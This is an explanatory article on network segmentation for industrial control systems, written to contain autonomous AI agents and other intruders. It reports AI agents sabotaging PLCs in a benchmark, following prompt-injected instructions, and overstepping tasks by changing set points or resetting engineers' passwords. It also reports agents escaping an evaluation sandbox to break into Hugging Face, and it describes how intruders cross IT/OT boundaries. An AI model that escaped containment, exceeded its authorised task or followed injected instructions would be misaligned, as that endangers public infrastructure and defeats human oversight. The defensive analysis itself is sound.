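# Segmenting IT, OT and industrial control networks to contain autonomous AI agents

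## Industrial networks and the agents that may enter them

Network segmentation divides a computer network into parts and allows only listed connections between them. Industrial companies use it mainly to separate information technology (IT) from operational technology (OT). IT is office computing, such as email, business software and staff laptops. OT is the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment, such as an assembly line, a pipeline or the ventilation of a large building. An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT that controls a physical process. Engineers designed these divisions with faults, malware and human intruders in mind. Autonomous AI agents are AI models with tools that choose and carry out their own steps toward a goal, and the same divisions now also limit which machines an agent can reach from wherever it starts.

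### One control loop and what surrounds it

In a small town's water system, a pump lifts water into a tower and gravity carries it to the taps. A sensor in the tower measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and pumps. The PLC holds a program and a set point, which is the level the operators want. For example, if the set point is eight metres and the reading is seven and a half, the program has the PLC send a command to start the pump. When the reading reaches eight metres, the PLC sends a command to stop it.

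The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the general form of this loop. A sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target and computes a response, and an actuator (here the pump) acts on the process. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents against real PLCs, describes the controller's part as a repeating scan. The controller reads the inputs, evaluates the logic and sends new commands, and the physical response supplies the inputs for the next scan. Each cycle of the loop takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process, and runs without a human operator.

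A change anywhere in that control loop can affect the water level. If the level reading is falsely low, a correct program will run the pump until the tower overflows. A wrong set point or program can also produce the wrong level, even when the sensor is accurate.

Among the other computers around the control loop is the human-machine interface (HMI), the screen where an operator watches the process and adjusts set points and other parameters. An intruder who controls the HMI can therefore push the process as far as the PLC's program allows. The HMI is also very often the operator's only view of equipment kilometres away, so a falsified display can hide a dangerous condition.

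Engineers use the engineering workstation to write the programs that PLCs run and load them onto the PLCs. Whoever controls it can replace the rules a PLC follows as well as change its settings. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with six other US bodies, describes one victim where intruders loaded a program that kept the PLC's ordinary functions but overrode the instructions responsible for safe operating limits. The agencies also found changes that had disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe with no warning to the operators.

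A historian is a database that records process measurements over time. It matters for segmentation because office staff want its data, so people in both the office and the plant have a reason to connect to it. A historian cannot move a valve by itself, but tampering with it would spoil the evidence that engineers use to work out what went wrong.

The safety system comes last. It is a set of separate controllers that shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. An intruder there could force a needless shutdown or, much worse, prevent a necessary one. According to NIST, engineers traditionally kept these controllers physically apart from the rest of the control system, though some modern designs let the two communicate. Full safety systems, with their own sensors, logic and actuators, are typical of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. A small waterworks may well have only alarm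 and shutdown logic inside its PLCs, the kind of logic that the intruders in the FBI's advisory switched off.

Intrusions affected water systems in several towns in the summer of 2026. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the pump at the treatment plant was not working. According to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, and nobody lost water because the tower usually holds two days' supply. In Plymouth, Minnesota, officials found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations. They disconnected the devices from the cellular network and ran the equipment by hand until they had resolved the breach.

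The FBI and US Environmental Protection Agency's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists worse effects, such as loss of pressure and flooding, and draws on incidents at utilities in at least seven states. Loss of pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The damage at each utility depended on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. The two agencies blame "malicious cyber actors" and do not mention AI agents, but a stopped pump would affect the town in the same way if an AI agent had caused it.

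### Why office security does not transfer

According to NIST, office computers last three to five years, while OT equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer. People lose a few minutes of work when an office server restarts, but restarting a controller can halt production or leave a process without control, so plants schedule outages days or weeks ahead. The vendor and the plant must both test a software patch before it can be installed during one of those outages. For some older operating systems, the vendor no longer issues patches.

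Industrial devices are often hard to protect. Many lack the computing power for encryption or event logs, and some have no password feature. Vendors' service agreements sometimes forbid customers to install other companies' security software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other federal bodies warn in *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) that an active scan, the routine technique of probing every machine on a network to see what answers, may knock an old device offline. Under NIST's rule, any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable.

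A known flaw in a PLC can stay unpatched for a long time, sometimes for the rest of the device's working life, so the device's protection has to come largely from the network around it.

Many industrial protocols, the agreed formats for messages between machines, also lack authentication, so a device cannot check who sent a message. Patching a single flaw would not fix this. OT networks were originally isolated, and designers could assume that anything connected to them belonged there. A PLC that uses such a protocol will carry out a well-formed command to stop the pump, whether it came from the HMI or from a laptop that a visitor plugged in. Many of these protocols also lack integrity checks, which would detect altered messages. As CISA put it in February 2026 guidance quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, "threat actors can impersonate a device or modify a message in transit".

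Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades, but few plants use them. To find out why, CISA worked with equipment makers and standards bodies and interviewed owners and operators, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* lists cost and concern about availability among the obstacles. As a compromise, some owners place a gateway in front of old equipment to authenticate its traffic, but this helps only on the part of the network the gateway covers.

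Network access to a PLC may be most of what an AI agent needs to disrupt the process it controls. Zhou and colleagues gave agents access to commercial PLCs connected to simulated processes, along with a description of the process, a harmful objective and public software for industrial protocols. They withheld the controller's program and the map of its variables. The agents brought about and sustained the harmful condition in 75 of 240 runs (31%). Access did not guarantee success, but the agents had started without plant-specific knowledge, a lack that one might have expected to protect the process.

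### The Purdue model and its erosion

Engineers usually describe a machine's place in an industrial company by its level in the Purdue model, which orders the company's functions from the physical process at the bottom to the business at the top. The right-hand column shows the level of each piece of the example town's equipment. Companies assign some of this equipment to different levels, especially the engineering workstation.

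| Level | Function | In the waterworks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The physical process, with its sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump, valves |
| 1 | Direct control | PLC |
| 2 | Supervision of the process | HMI, often the engineering workstation |
| 3 | Running the site as a whole | Historian, maintenance planning |
| 4 | Business | Billing, purchasing, email |

The levels also operate on different time scales. The encyclopedia article *Purdue Enterprise Reference Architecture* gives a time frame from months down to shifts for Level 4, and from shifts down to seconds for Level 3. Security guidance often adds a Level 5 for the company-wide network above the individual site.

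The model is named after Purdue University in Indiana, where Theodore Williams headed an industrial control laboratory and developed the model with a consortium of companies from the mid-1980s onward. Williams was also president of ISA, the professional body now called the International Society of Automation, according to PERA, the website he founded with Gary Rathwell. ISA published the architecture in 1992. Its ISA-95 committee turned the model into a standard in 2000, according to Control Global's *Is the PERA model still pertinent?* (2022).

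That work aimed to integrate factory computing with business computing, and the model was applied to security only later. NIST now offers it as one way to organise segmentation, with the rule that only adjacent levels may connect, so a Level 4 machine should never communicate directly with anything at Level 2, 1 or 0. ISA's page about the standard also presents the Purdue model as a description of network segmentation. Control Global objects that it is a model of functions, which people mistake for a network design because real systems resemble it so closely. The objection seems right. In practice, a network needs equipment that enforces the rule, because labelling a PLC "Level 1" on a diagram doesn't block any traffic.

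Newer connections fit the diagram badly. Control Global points to cloud services and virtual sensors that sit outside Level 4. NIST makes a similar point about the industrial internet of things, its term for networked sensors and instruments that use internet connections to improve a plant's operations. Remote support is another poor fit. A vendor who maintains pumps in forty towns can avoid driving to them by installing a cheap cellular modem beside each PLC. The PLC is still at Level 1 on paper, but the modem may connect it directly to the public internet.

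*CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the July 2026 attacks affected over 100 US water and wastewater systems, and that many of the PLCs connected directly to cellular modems, with no firewall or gateway in between. At those sites, a strict boundary between the office and the control room would have made no difference, because the intruders never had to cross it. The FBI and EPA also noted that third parties had provided several victims with similar network set-ups, so one contractor's practices may expose many customers in the same way.

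### Agents, and how one comes to be inside

An AI agent consists of a language model, a set of tools and a program, often called a runner, that connects them. Zhou and colleagues describe a cycle in which the model selects one action, the runner checks and executes it, and the model uses the result to select the next. On an industrial network, the result might be a controller's reply, a list of files or a refused connection. US agencies use the term "SI agent", where SI stands for "super intelligence". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA dated October 2026, gives much the same definition.

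An attacker may bring in an agent as a tool, set its goal and leave some or all of the intrusion to it. A company's own agent can also become an attacker's tool if it follows instructions the attacker has planted in something it reads, which is called prompt injection. NIST, NSA and CISA class the resulting actions as instructed, since an adversary directed them.

An agent that belongs to the company or a contractor can also exceed its task without anyone intending harm. For example, a maintenance agent told to find out why one pump keeps tripping might test a theory by changing a set point at a second station that nobody asked it to touch.

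Finally, an agent may enter an industrial network after escaping another organisation's test, in which AI developers measure their models' hacking ability on mock targets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped such a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The three agencies class both this case and the overstepping maintenance agent as "uninstructed" action, which may occur during development, evaluation or ordinary use. Their examples include agents that manipulate physical actuators without authorisation.

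For the defender, these agents differ most in their foothold, the first machine or account that the intruder controls. An escaped agent will usually arrive over the internet, like any outside intruder. An attacker's agent starts from whatever the attacker has already compromised. The contractor's agent is in some ways the hardest to deal with, because it starts with a valid account and a connection that someone deliberately set up for it.

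### What a boundary checks

In a flat network, any machine can connect to any other. If the example waterworks had a flat network, the billing clerk's laptop could connect to the PLC in the pump house, and with an unauthenticated protocol that connection could be enough to stop the pump. With segmentation, the owner lists the connections that the work requires, such as HMI to PLC, and equipment at the boundaries between segments blocks the rest, including the laptop's connection to the PLC.

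The usual equipment for this is a firewall, a device or program on the path between two parts of a network that blocks any traffic its rules do not allow. The simplest kind checks each packet's source, destination and intended service. Others also track open connections, so that they let replies through but block unsolicited messages. Some vendors sell OT firewalls that can interpret industrial protocols, and these can let readings out of a PLC while blocking commands to it.

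A virtual local area network (VLAN) separates machines that plug into the same switch, the box that joins their cables. In NIST's example, the owner of an eight-port switch assigns ports 1 to 4 to one VLAN and ports 5 to 8 to another, so machines in one group have no direct connection to machines in the other. Traffic between the groups has to go through a router or firewall, where the owner can apply rules. This is cheaper than a second set of cables and switches, but the separation depends entirely on settings, and CISA warns that people get them wrong.

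Firewall rules and VLAN settings apply regardless of a connection's purpose. If only the HMI and the engineering workstation may connect to the PLC, a connection from the clerk's laptop fails whether it is attempted by a criminal group's agent, the company's own billing agent investigating a discrepancy in the meter readings, or an agent from a distant laboratory's test that has mistaken the waterworks for part of the exercise. Safeguards in the agent itself are much less useful to the town. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop an attacker who picks another model, and a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning is available only to whoever runs the agent. In two of the three cases, that is someone outside the company.

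Because a firewall does not check the purpose of a connection, it also cannot prevent misuse of the connections its rules allow. A contractor's agent with legitimate access to the engineering workstation can load a bad program as easily as a good one, and the firewall will pass both. NIST points out that boundary devices also do nothing to stop lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one compromised machine to others inside the boundary. How much an agent gains from its first machine therefore depends heavily on which other machines are on the same side of the boundary.

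## What an intruder can reach in flat and segmented networks

Security researchers often represent a network as a directed graph, in which each point, or node, is a machine. An arrow, or edge, runs from machine A to machine B when the network's rules let A open a connection to B and the intruder has a way to use that connection, such as a password for B or a flaw in B's software. The intruder's reach is every machine that a chain of arrows from the foothold leads to.

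Edges have a direction because permission often runs one way. A waterworks, for instance, may let its HMI open connections to a PLC but block the PLC from opening connections to the HMI. Because an intruder also needs a password or a flaw to exploit, an office network has far fewer edges than its permissions alone would allow, since machines there usually require a login and receive patches. This requirement removes far fewer edges in OT, where many protocols lack authentication, so what an intruder can reach there depends almost entirely on the firewall rules.

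### An example plant

An invented plant has 235 machines. The office has 200, and 5 are servers in an industrial DMZ, a buffer zone between IT and OT where every connection from either side ends. The other 30 are on the OT network: 2 engineering workstations, 6 HMIs, 20 PLCs and 2 safety controllers. The PLCs are divided into four cells of five. A cell is a group of equipment, such as a production line, that does one job.

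The first design is flat, so the DMZ exists only in name.

The second design has a boundary between IT and OT. Office and OT machines may connect only to machines in their own network and to the DMZ servers. One DMZ server is a jump host, a guarded computer that remote users must go through to reach OT. Only the jump host may open connections into the OT network, and it can connect to all 30 machines there.

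The third design keeps that boundary and adds divisions inside OT. Each HMI may connect to the five PLCs in one cell and to the DMZ server that collects process data. PLCs may connect only to other PLCs in their cell. The jump host may connect only to the two engineering workstations. Both workstations may connect to all 20 PLCs, and one may also connect to the safety controllers. The rules block all other connections.

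The table shows how many other machines an intruder can reach in each design, with the number of OT machines among them in brackets. It assumes the worst case, in which the intruder can use every connection the rules allow.

| Design | Office machine, one step | Office machine, any number of steps | HMI, one step | HMI, any number of steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 234 (30) | 234 (30) | 234 (29) | 234 (29) |
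| IT and OT divided | 204 (0) | 234 (30) | 34 (29) | 34 (29) |
| OT divided as well | 204 (0) | 228 (24) | 6 (5) | 6 (5) |

The IT/OT boundary removes every direct connection from the office to OT, but an intruder who takes over the jump host can reach all 30 OT machines in a second step. The divisions inside OT add a third step, through an engineering workstation, but put only the six HMIs out of reach. Losing access to the HMIs matters little to an intruder who can already reprogram the PLCs.

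The internal divisions matter much more when an intruder starts at an HMI. They cut the number of machines the intruder can reach from 34 to 6, and extra steps don't increase it. The intruder can still disrupt one cell but can't reach the other 15 PLCs or the safety controllers.

The office figures depend almost entirely on the jump host. If the intruder has no password for it and finds no flaw in it, the edges into it disappear, and an intruder on an office machine can reach only 203 machines in either divided design, none of them in OT. A contractor's maintenance agent with a valid account on the jump host has that edge from the start.

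### Direct and eventual reach in real networks

The gap between one step and many also appears in two real office networks analysed in *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021). One was a university's network of 300 machines, and the other was a care organisation's network of 238. Both organisations had adopted microsegmentation, which divides a network into small groups of machines or single machines. The paper compares each network's graph of allowed connections with a flat version of the same network.

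| | University | Care organisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowed connections, flat | 90,000 | 56,644 |
| Allowed connections, microsegmented | 4,045 | 3,007 |
| Fall in average direct reach | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Fall in reach over any number of steps | 5.6% | 27.3% |

Microsegmentation blocked about 95% of direct connections, but most machines could still reach most others in two or three steps. Basta and colleagues attribute the remaining paths to shared management services, such as login and backup servers, which connect to almost everything. The university had more of these services. A score that combined the paths with the severity of known software flaws improved by only 20% on average at the university, because microsegmentation did not fix the flaws.

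One of the four researchers behind these results works for ditno, which sells microsegmentation. The flat version was hypothetical and let every machine connect to every other, which makes any division look good. Neither network was industrial, but the role of the management servers probably carries over to plants, where a jump host or an engineering workstation has many connections for the same reason.

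An owner should therefore restrict the best-connected machines first. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) tested this on a graph of users and the machines they could log in to. For a given number of cuts, starting with the best-connected machines reduced an intruder's reach the most. This order also required more new accounts, and people may resist using several accounts to do one job.

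A single average can hide such differences. *How segmented is my network?* (Dube, 2026) defines a network's flatness F as the number of pairs of machines that may communicate, divided by the number of possible pairs. In a network of n machines, each machine can connect directly to (n − 1) × F others on average. The example plant has 27,495 possible pairs. The second design allows 21,485 of them, so F is 0.78, and the third allows 21,020, so F is 0.76. F barely changes because most of the allowed pairs are between office machines, even though the HMI's reach falls from 34 machines to 6.

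Dube shows that an owner can estimate F to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, by testing 97 random pairs. That estimate would be far too coarse to detect the new divisions in the example. But F for the 30 OT machines alone falls from 1 to 0.26, so a plant would do better to measure its OT network separately. Dube also notes that F does not count movement that takes several steps.

The graph can also change while the plant is running. According to *Safety Graph* (2026), responses to a fault, such as diagnostic checks and maintenance modes, can temporarily open connections or expose machines. In the example plant, an alarm in one cell might lead an engineer to connect a diagnostic laptop that can also connect to the office. Until someone unplugged the laptop, an intruder in the office could reach that cell through it, without using the jump host. An audit of the firewall rules on a normal day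 would miss this path.

### Repeated tries and shared weaknesses

The counts so far treat each edge as either usable or not. Often, though, an intruder has some chance of getting through, for example by finding a badly chosen password. Suppose each try at a boundary succeeds independently with probability p. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.05, the chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is about 64%.

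An intruder with a 64% chance of crossing each of three independent boundaries in 20 tries has about a 26% chance of crossing all three (0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64). If one password opens all three, the intruder needs to find it only once, so the chance rises to 64%. The same would happen if all three were firewalls of the same model with the same flaw.

| Tries at each boundary | One boundary | Three independent boundaries | Three boundaries, one password |
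| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 0.0125% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% | 64% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% | 99% |

If each try has a 5% chance of getting through a boundary, an intruder who tries each boundary once is 400 times less likely to get through three independent boundaries than through one. With 20 tries at each boundary, the intruder is only about 2.4 times less likely to get through all three, and with 100 tries the two extra boundaries hardly matter. Strengthening each boundary has a similar limit. If the owner reduces the chance per try from 5% to 1%, the chance that 20 tries get through one boundary falls from 64% to 18%, but 100 tries bring it back to 63%. If the owner removes a connection altogether, no number of tries will get an intruder through on that route.

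AI agents can raise n because retrying takes little human time or money. A human intruder must spend hours on each new attempt, while an agent's operator can start another run or several at once. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a run on a hacking task with a limit of 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Twenty average runs would cost about $200. The agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so longer runs also helped.

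AISI's tasks did not involve breaking into a plant. On a live network, an account lockout or an alert operator can end an attacker's attempts early, but the cost of computing is unlikely to limit them to 20.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. If one plant in ten has a boundary flaw that each try finds half the time, and the other nine have no flaw, a single try succeeds 5% of the time on average, as before. But after 20 tries at each plant, the intruder has almost certainly entered the flawed plant and none of the others, so the average success rate is 10% rather than the 64% that independence would give.

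*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) works out the general case for language models. On any single problem, repeated independent attempts follow the formula above. The average success rate over many problems can rise much more slowly, because the hardest ones stay unsolved after a great many attempts. AISI similarly warns that some runs reach a problem the model cannot solve with any budget.

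Tries can also depend on each other in the intruder's favour. An agent that keeps notes on its failures may choose better on the next attempt, so p rises. For both reasons, 64% is not a forecast for any particular plant. The calculation is more useful for comparing designs. It also shows why an owner who counts boundaries should first check whether they share a password, a supplier or an administrator.

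### Attack graphs of a water plant and a power grid

*An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* (Miranda, Banjar and colleagues, 2026) applies both ideas, paths and probabilities, to a Siemens reference design for water treatment plants. Three of the six researchers work for Siemens. The design has a front firewall between the office and the DMZ, and a back firewall between the DMZ and two control zones, one with PLCs at remote sites and the other with the main process controllers. The software starts at a chosen machine and looks for connected machines with known flaws that an intruder could exploit from there. It then repeats the search from each machine the intruder could take over.

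When the network was configured as designed, a flaw in the front firewall exposed the DMZ but neither control zone. The researchers then added one misconfiguration to the back firewall, and the simulated intruder could reach PLCs in the remote zone. A similar weakness in a network switch let it reach the central plant too. When they instead removed the flaw from the front firewall, no path remained from outside networks to the control equipment.

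That last result applies only to an intruder who starts outside. In another simulation, the intruder started at a PLC at a remote station and moved through a gateway to equipment at two other stations, without passing through the front firewall. This resembles the water attacks of July 2026, in which many of the PLCs connected directly to cellular modems.

Miranda and colleagues estimated probabilities by multiplying the chances of exploiting each flaw along a path, then combining all the paths to a device as if they were independent. The results were 81% for two PLC models, over 99.99% for some gateways and under 2% for two network management systems. The chances for each flaw came from a public scoring system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it anywhere in the world. The software also did not account for patches and allowed the attack to start from any other device, so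 the odds would be different for an intruder in the office network.

The assumption of independence probably also makes the published percentages too high wherever paths share a flaw. All 15 paths to one communications module end with the same flaw, which has a score of about 4%. If every attempt to exploit that flaw on this module would have the same result, the chance of compromising the module cannot exceed about 4%, however many paths lead to it. The formula gives 28% because it treats each path as an independent chance.

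Unlike the studies above, *A Trilevel Model for Segmentation of the Power Transmission Grid Cyber Network* (2021) estimates physical damage. It calculates how much electricity supply customers would lose if an attacker with fixed resources chose the most harmful targets. The best segmentation reduced the worst-case loss by 55.7% in a standard test grid with 30 junctions and an invented control network, and by 28.6% in another example. The attacker could still cut some supply in the 30-junction grid, but no longer had enough resources to attack the most damaging combination of substations. The model assumes that entering each part of the network takes a fixed amount of resources, so segmentation would help less if easy retries reduced that amount.

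### How mixed real segments are

In September 2026 the security company Forescout published an analysis of 47,700 network segments. The sample covered more than 2.5 million devices at 209 organisations, according to a Japanese summary of the study, *OTネットワークのIT・IoT混在で横展開リスク* (三村, 2026). Forescout classified the devices as IT, OT, medical or internet of things (IoT), which includes networked cameras. Of the segments with at least one OT device, 13% had only OT devices, the figure in the headline of *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026).

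"Fully isolated" here means only that no other category of device shares the segment. As 三村 points out, Forescout did not test whether firewalls or access rules worked, so the figure does not mean that intruders could move freely through the other 87%, since a mixed segment may have strict rules between individual machines. Conversely, the 30 OT machines in the second design of the example plant would form an "isolated" segment, even though one compromised HMI could reach every PLC and both safety controllers.

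The result also depends on how Forescout classifies devices. Engineering workstations are often ordinary PCs, and if the analysis counts them as IT, some well-designed control networks will appear mixed. The public summary gives no collection period, regional breakdown or number of organisations in each industry, so it is hard to know how well the 13% represents factories or utilities.

Forescout also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its report advises keeping an inventory of devices and breaking up large segments, and its *Network Segmentation* advertises Forescout products for identifying and segmenting devices. The advice may be sound, but customers who follow it are likely buyers of those products.

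Segments that mix device types give intruders footholds. *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that only 2% of segments with networked cameras contained nothing else, and that cameras typically shared a segment with workstations and servers. In early 2025, the Akira ransomware group used a camera to get around the security software on a victim's computers.

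Claroty, another security vendor, found a different kind of mixing in a larger sample of over 45 million devices at more than 30,000 sites, including hospitals and commercial buildings. *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that industrial sites had 963 game consoles, 89.5% of them on production networks. That is few for so large a sample, and Claroty rated only 30 of them as high risk. But a plant's network diagram is unlikely to include a game console, so a count of what an intruder can reach would miss it if based on the diagram.

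## The boundary between the office network and the plant

Few companies can cut every connection between the office and the plant, because managers want production figures and the control system needs software updates from outside. An industrial DMZ lets both through without any office machine connecting directly to one in the plant. NIST's guide to OT security, by Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023), sets the general rule that all communication between the business network and the plant must go through services in the DMZ.

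### A report going out, an update coming in

Suppose the town's waterworks has a DMZ with a firewall on each side, and the manager wants to know how much water the pumps moved yesterday. The historian on the OT network collects these figures from the PLCs. Every few minutes, it opens a connection to a replica, a server in the DMZ that holds a copy of the historian's records, and sends the latest readings. That connection ends at the replica. In the morning, the manager's laptop opens a separate connection from the office to the replica, which supplies yesterday's total from its own copy.

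An intruder on the laptop could also query the replica, and might find a flaw that lets them take it over. The manager's reports would then be unreliable. But the OT-side firewall blocks any connection the replica tries to open to the plant, and the HMI gets its readings from the PLCs, so the operator would still see the true water level.

Software updates travel the other way. When a vendor releases a patch for the engineering workstation, an update server in the DMZ downloads it from the vendor's website. Staff check the vendor's digital signature, which would reveal any change made to the file after signing, then scan the file for malware and test it on a spare machine. At the next planned outage, the engineering workstation opens a connection to the update server and fetches the patch, so there is never a direct connection between the workstation and the vendor's website.

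The two firewalls need only these rules for both jobs:

| Machine that opens the connection | Machine that accepts it | What passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Historian (OT) | Replica historian (DMZ) | New process records |
| Manager's laptop (IT) | Replica historian (DMZ) | Requests for reports |
| Update server (DMZ) | Vendor's website | Downloads of patches |
| Engineering workstation (OT) | Update server (DMZ) | Downloads of tested patches |
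| Any other machine | Any other machine | Nothing |

The DMZ breaks up connections, but it can't make their contents safe. If criminals tampered with the patch before the vendor signed it, the signature would still be valid, and only the scan or the trial might catch the problem. An intruder who controlled the update server could also replace the patch with another file, so the workstation should check the signature again after the download.

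*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven agencies in other countries, advises owners to keep industrial protocols inside OT and to send data to the office over standard encrypted protocols such as HTTPS. An office laptop then has no route for the industrial-protocol messages that start or stop a pump.

DMZ servers are also easier to maintain than PLCs, because staff can update or replace them without stopping the process. Stouffer and colleagues recommend patching the DMZ servers first whenever possible.

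### Default deny and the direction of connections

The table's last row is a default-deny rule, under which the firewalls block everything that no other row allows. If nobody is sure which connections the plant needs, Stouffer and colleagues suggest temporarily letting all traffic through, recording it and writing the rules from the logs. This may also reveal undocumented connections. But if an intruder or a straying agent is already active, its connections will be in the logs too, so staff need a reason for each connection they allow.

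NCSC wants machines inside OT to open all connections that cross the boundary. The firewall can then let replies in without leaving any port (a numbered entry point for one kind of connection) open to the outside. An agent that probed the plant from an office machine would get no answer. Remote support is an exception, because the vendor has to start the session. NCSC wants these sessions to go through an intermediary in the DMZ, such as the jump host in the example plant.

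Outbound connections need limits as well. A malicious program inside the plant can connect to its owner's server on the internet and receive commands in the replies. According to Stouffer and colleagues, companies differ considerably in how they control traffic leaving the plant, and the rules for it should be as strict as those for incoming traffic. In the waterworks, the historian may contact the replica and nothing else outside OT.

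### One-way gateways

Even a connection that the plant opens carries traffic both ways. The replica has to acknowledge what it receives, and if the historian's software mishandles a malformed reply, an intruder who controls the replica may be able to use that flaw to get into the plant network.

A one-way gateway, or data diode, closes that path physically. In a common design, an optical fibre runs from a light source at the plant's end to a detector at the DMZ's end. The plant's end has no detector and the DMZ's end has no light source, so an intruder in the DMZ can't send a signal back through the fibre, whatever software they run. A firewall with the wrong settings can let traffic through, but NCSC points out that with a diode, a wrong setting can't restore two-way communication.

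Much network software can't work over a one-way link because it needs acknowledgements. A gateway therefore usually has a computer at each end. The plant computer receives the historian's data, acknowledges it and transmits it as a one-way stream. The DMZ computer rebuilds the records into a replica. It can't request lost data again, so the plant computer may send everything more than once. NCSC also describes a simpler arrangement that uses firewall rules and a protocol that needs no acknowledgements, but that again depends on settings.

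A diode that points outward blocks messages from the DMZ into the plant. If it is the only link, an AI agent in the office cannot get a message through, however often it tries. The diode would not protect a pump house with its own cellular modem. Its position also determines which equipment it protects. Stouffer and colleagues give the example of a gateway between Levels 2 and 3 of the Purdue model, which protects the controllers and HMIs from problems at higher levels. A historian at Level 3 would still be exposed.

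However, jobs that need a reply can't run over that link. A vendor can't run a support session, the office can't send production orders, and the engineering workstation can't fetch a patch from the DMZ, because each of these requires data to travel inward. Staff could carry updates in on removable media that they have checked, or the owner could install a second diode that points inward. The second diode would guarantee the direction of the data but would not check whether the data was harmful.

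The NCSC advises against joining two diodes with software to make a two-way link, because software on the plant's side would again have to process untrusted data. Owners who need traffic in both directions can use a cross-domain solution, a set of controls that includes hardware to check the structure of incoming data before any software reads it.

Data that leaves through a diode can still help an intruder. The *Quick reference guide* (2024), an international summary of OT security principles hosted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), compares details of a plant's controllers, vendors and protocols to a treasure map. The replica of plant data should therefore hold only what the office needs.

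### Shared directories, backups and computers with two network cards

Even when both firewalls are set up correctly, an intruder can cross the boundary through something the two networks share, such as the user directory. This directory, often Microsoft's Active Directory, holds people's accounts and determines who may log in to which machine. If the plant's computers use the office directory, the firewalls have to allow directory traffic. They therefore won't stop an intruder who controls the directory from creating an account with full rights on the engineering workstation, or from sending new settings to every HMI that uses the directory.

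An AI agent could misuse a shared directory even if no intruder is involved. For example, a help-desk agent with permission to reset office passwords might also be able to reset a control engineer's password and log in as that engineer.

In their guide, Stouffer and colleagues describe one design with a separate login server for OT users. They also warn that a central account policy that is harmless on an office laptop, such as automatic logoff, could interfere with an operator's work in the plant. Scott Reynolds, ISA's president, says in Control Global's *ISA shows how to segment networks for security* that companies still put plant networks on corporate directories.

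CISA (2025) and the US Coast Guard found similar problems when they searched the network of a US infrastructure operator for signs of intruders. The operator had poor separation between IT and OT, and many workstations shared local administrator accounts. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. CISA, Coast Guard Issue Wake-Up Call for Critical Infrastructure*, ordinary office accounts could connect directly to the control system's VLAN, and the operator had no secure jump host. An intruder with one employee's stolen password might therefore have been able to reach the control system, even though it had its own VLAN.

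A shared backup system gives an intruder similar power because it must be able to read the files on every machine it protects and overwrite them after a failure. An intruder who controls it could delete the plant's backups before damaging the originals, or replace the real control program with an altered one. Stouffer and colleagues recommend several layers of backups, with recent local copies for quick repairs and secure copies for recovery from a massive attack.

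The crudest bridge is a computer with two network cards, one connected to the office and the other to the plant. OT ICS Monitor, an anonymous website, lists historians connected this way among common failures. This arrangement avoids the work of setting up a replica, but an intruder who takes over the historian from the office can then connect to the plant without passing through either firewall.

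### Ukraine, 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had entered the companies' office networks more than six months earlier through infected email attachments, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). SANS is a security training institute, and E-ISAC shares threat information among North American power companies.

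The intruders stole passwords and targeted the directory. They then used valid accounts to enter the control networks over the same virtual private networks (VPNs), or encrypted connections, that the companies' staff used. These VPNs appear to have required only a password. The intruders used the operators' control software to open circuit breakers at 27 or more substations. The industrial security company Dragos gives the number as 30 in its retrospective, *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*.

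The outage came from the ordinary controls. Malware delayed the repair by wiping computers and disabling devices that carried commands to the substations. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours, but they ran their networks under constraints for months afterwards.

SEL, a maker of power grid equipment, reports that a router separated the companies' office and control networks but that the firewall rules were wrong. The firewall also allowed remote-control sessions out of the control network, which strict outbound rules would block.

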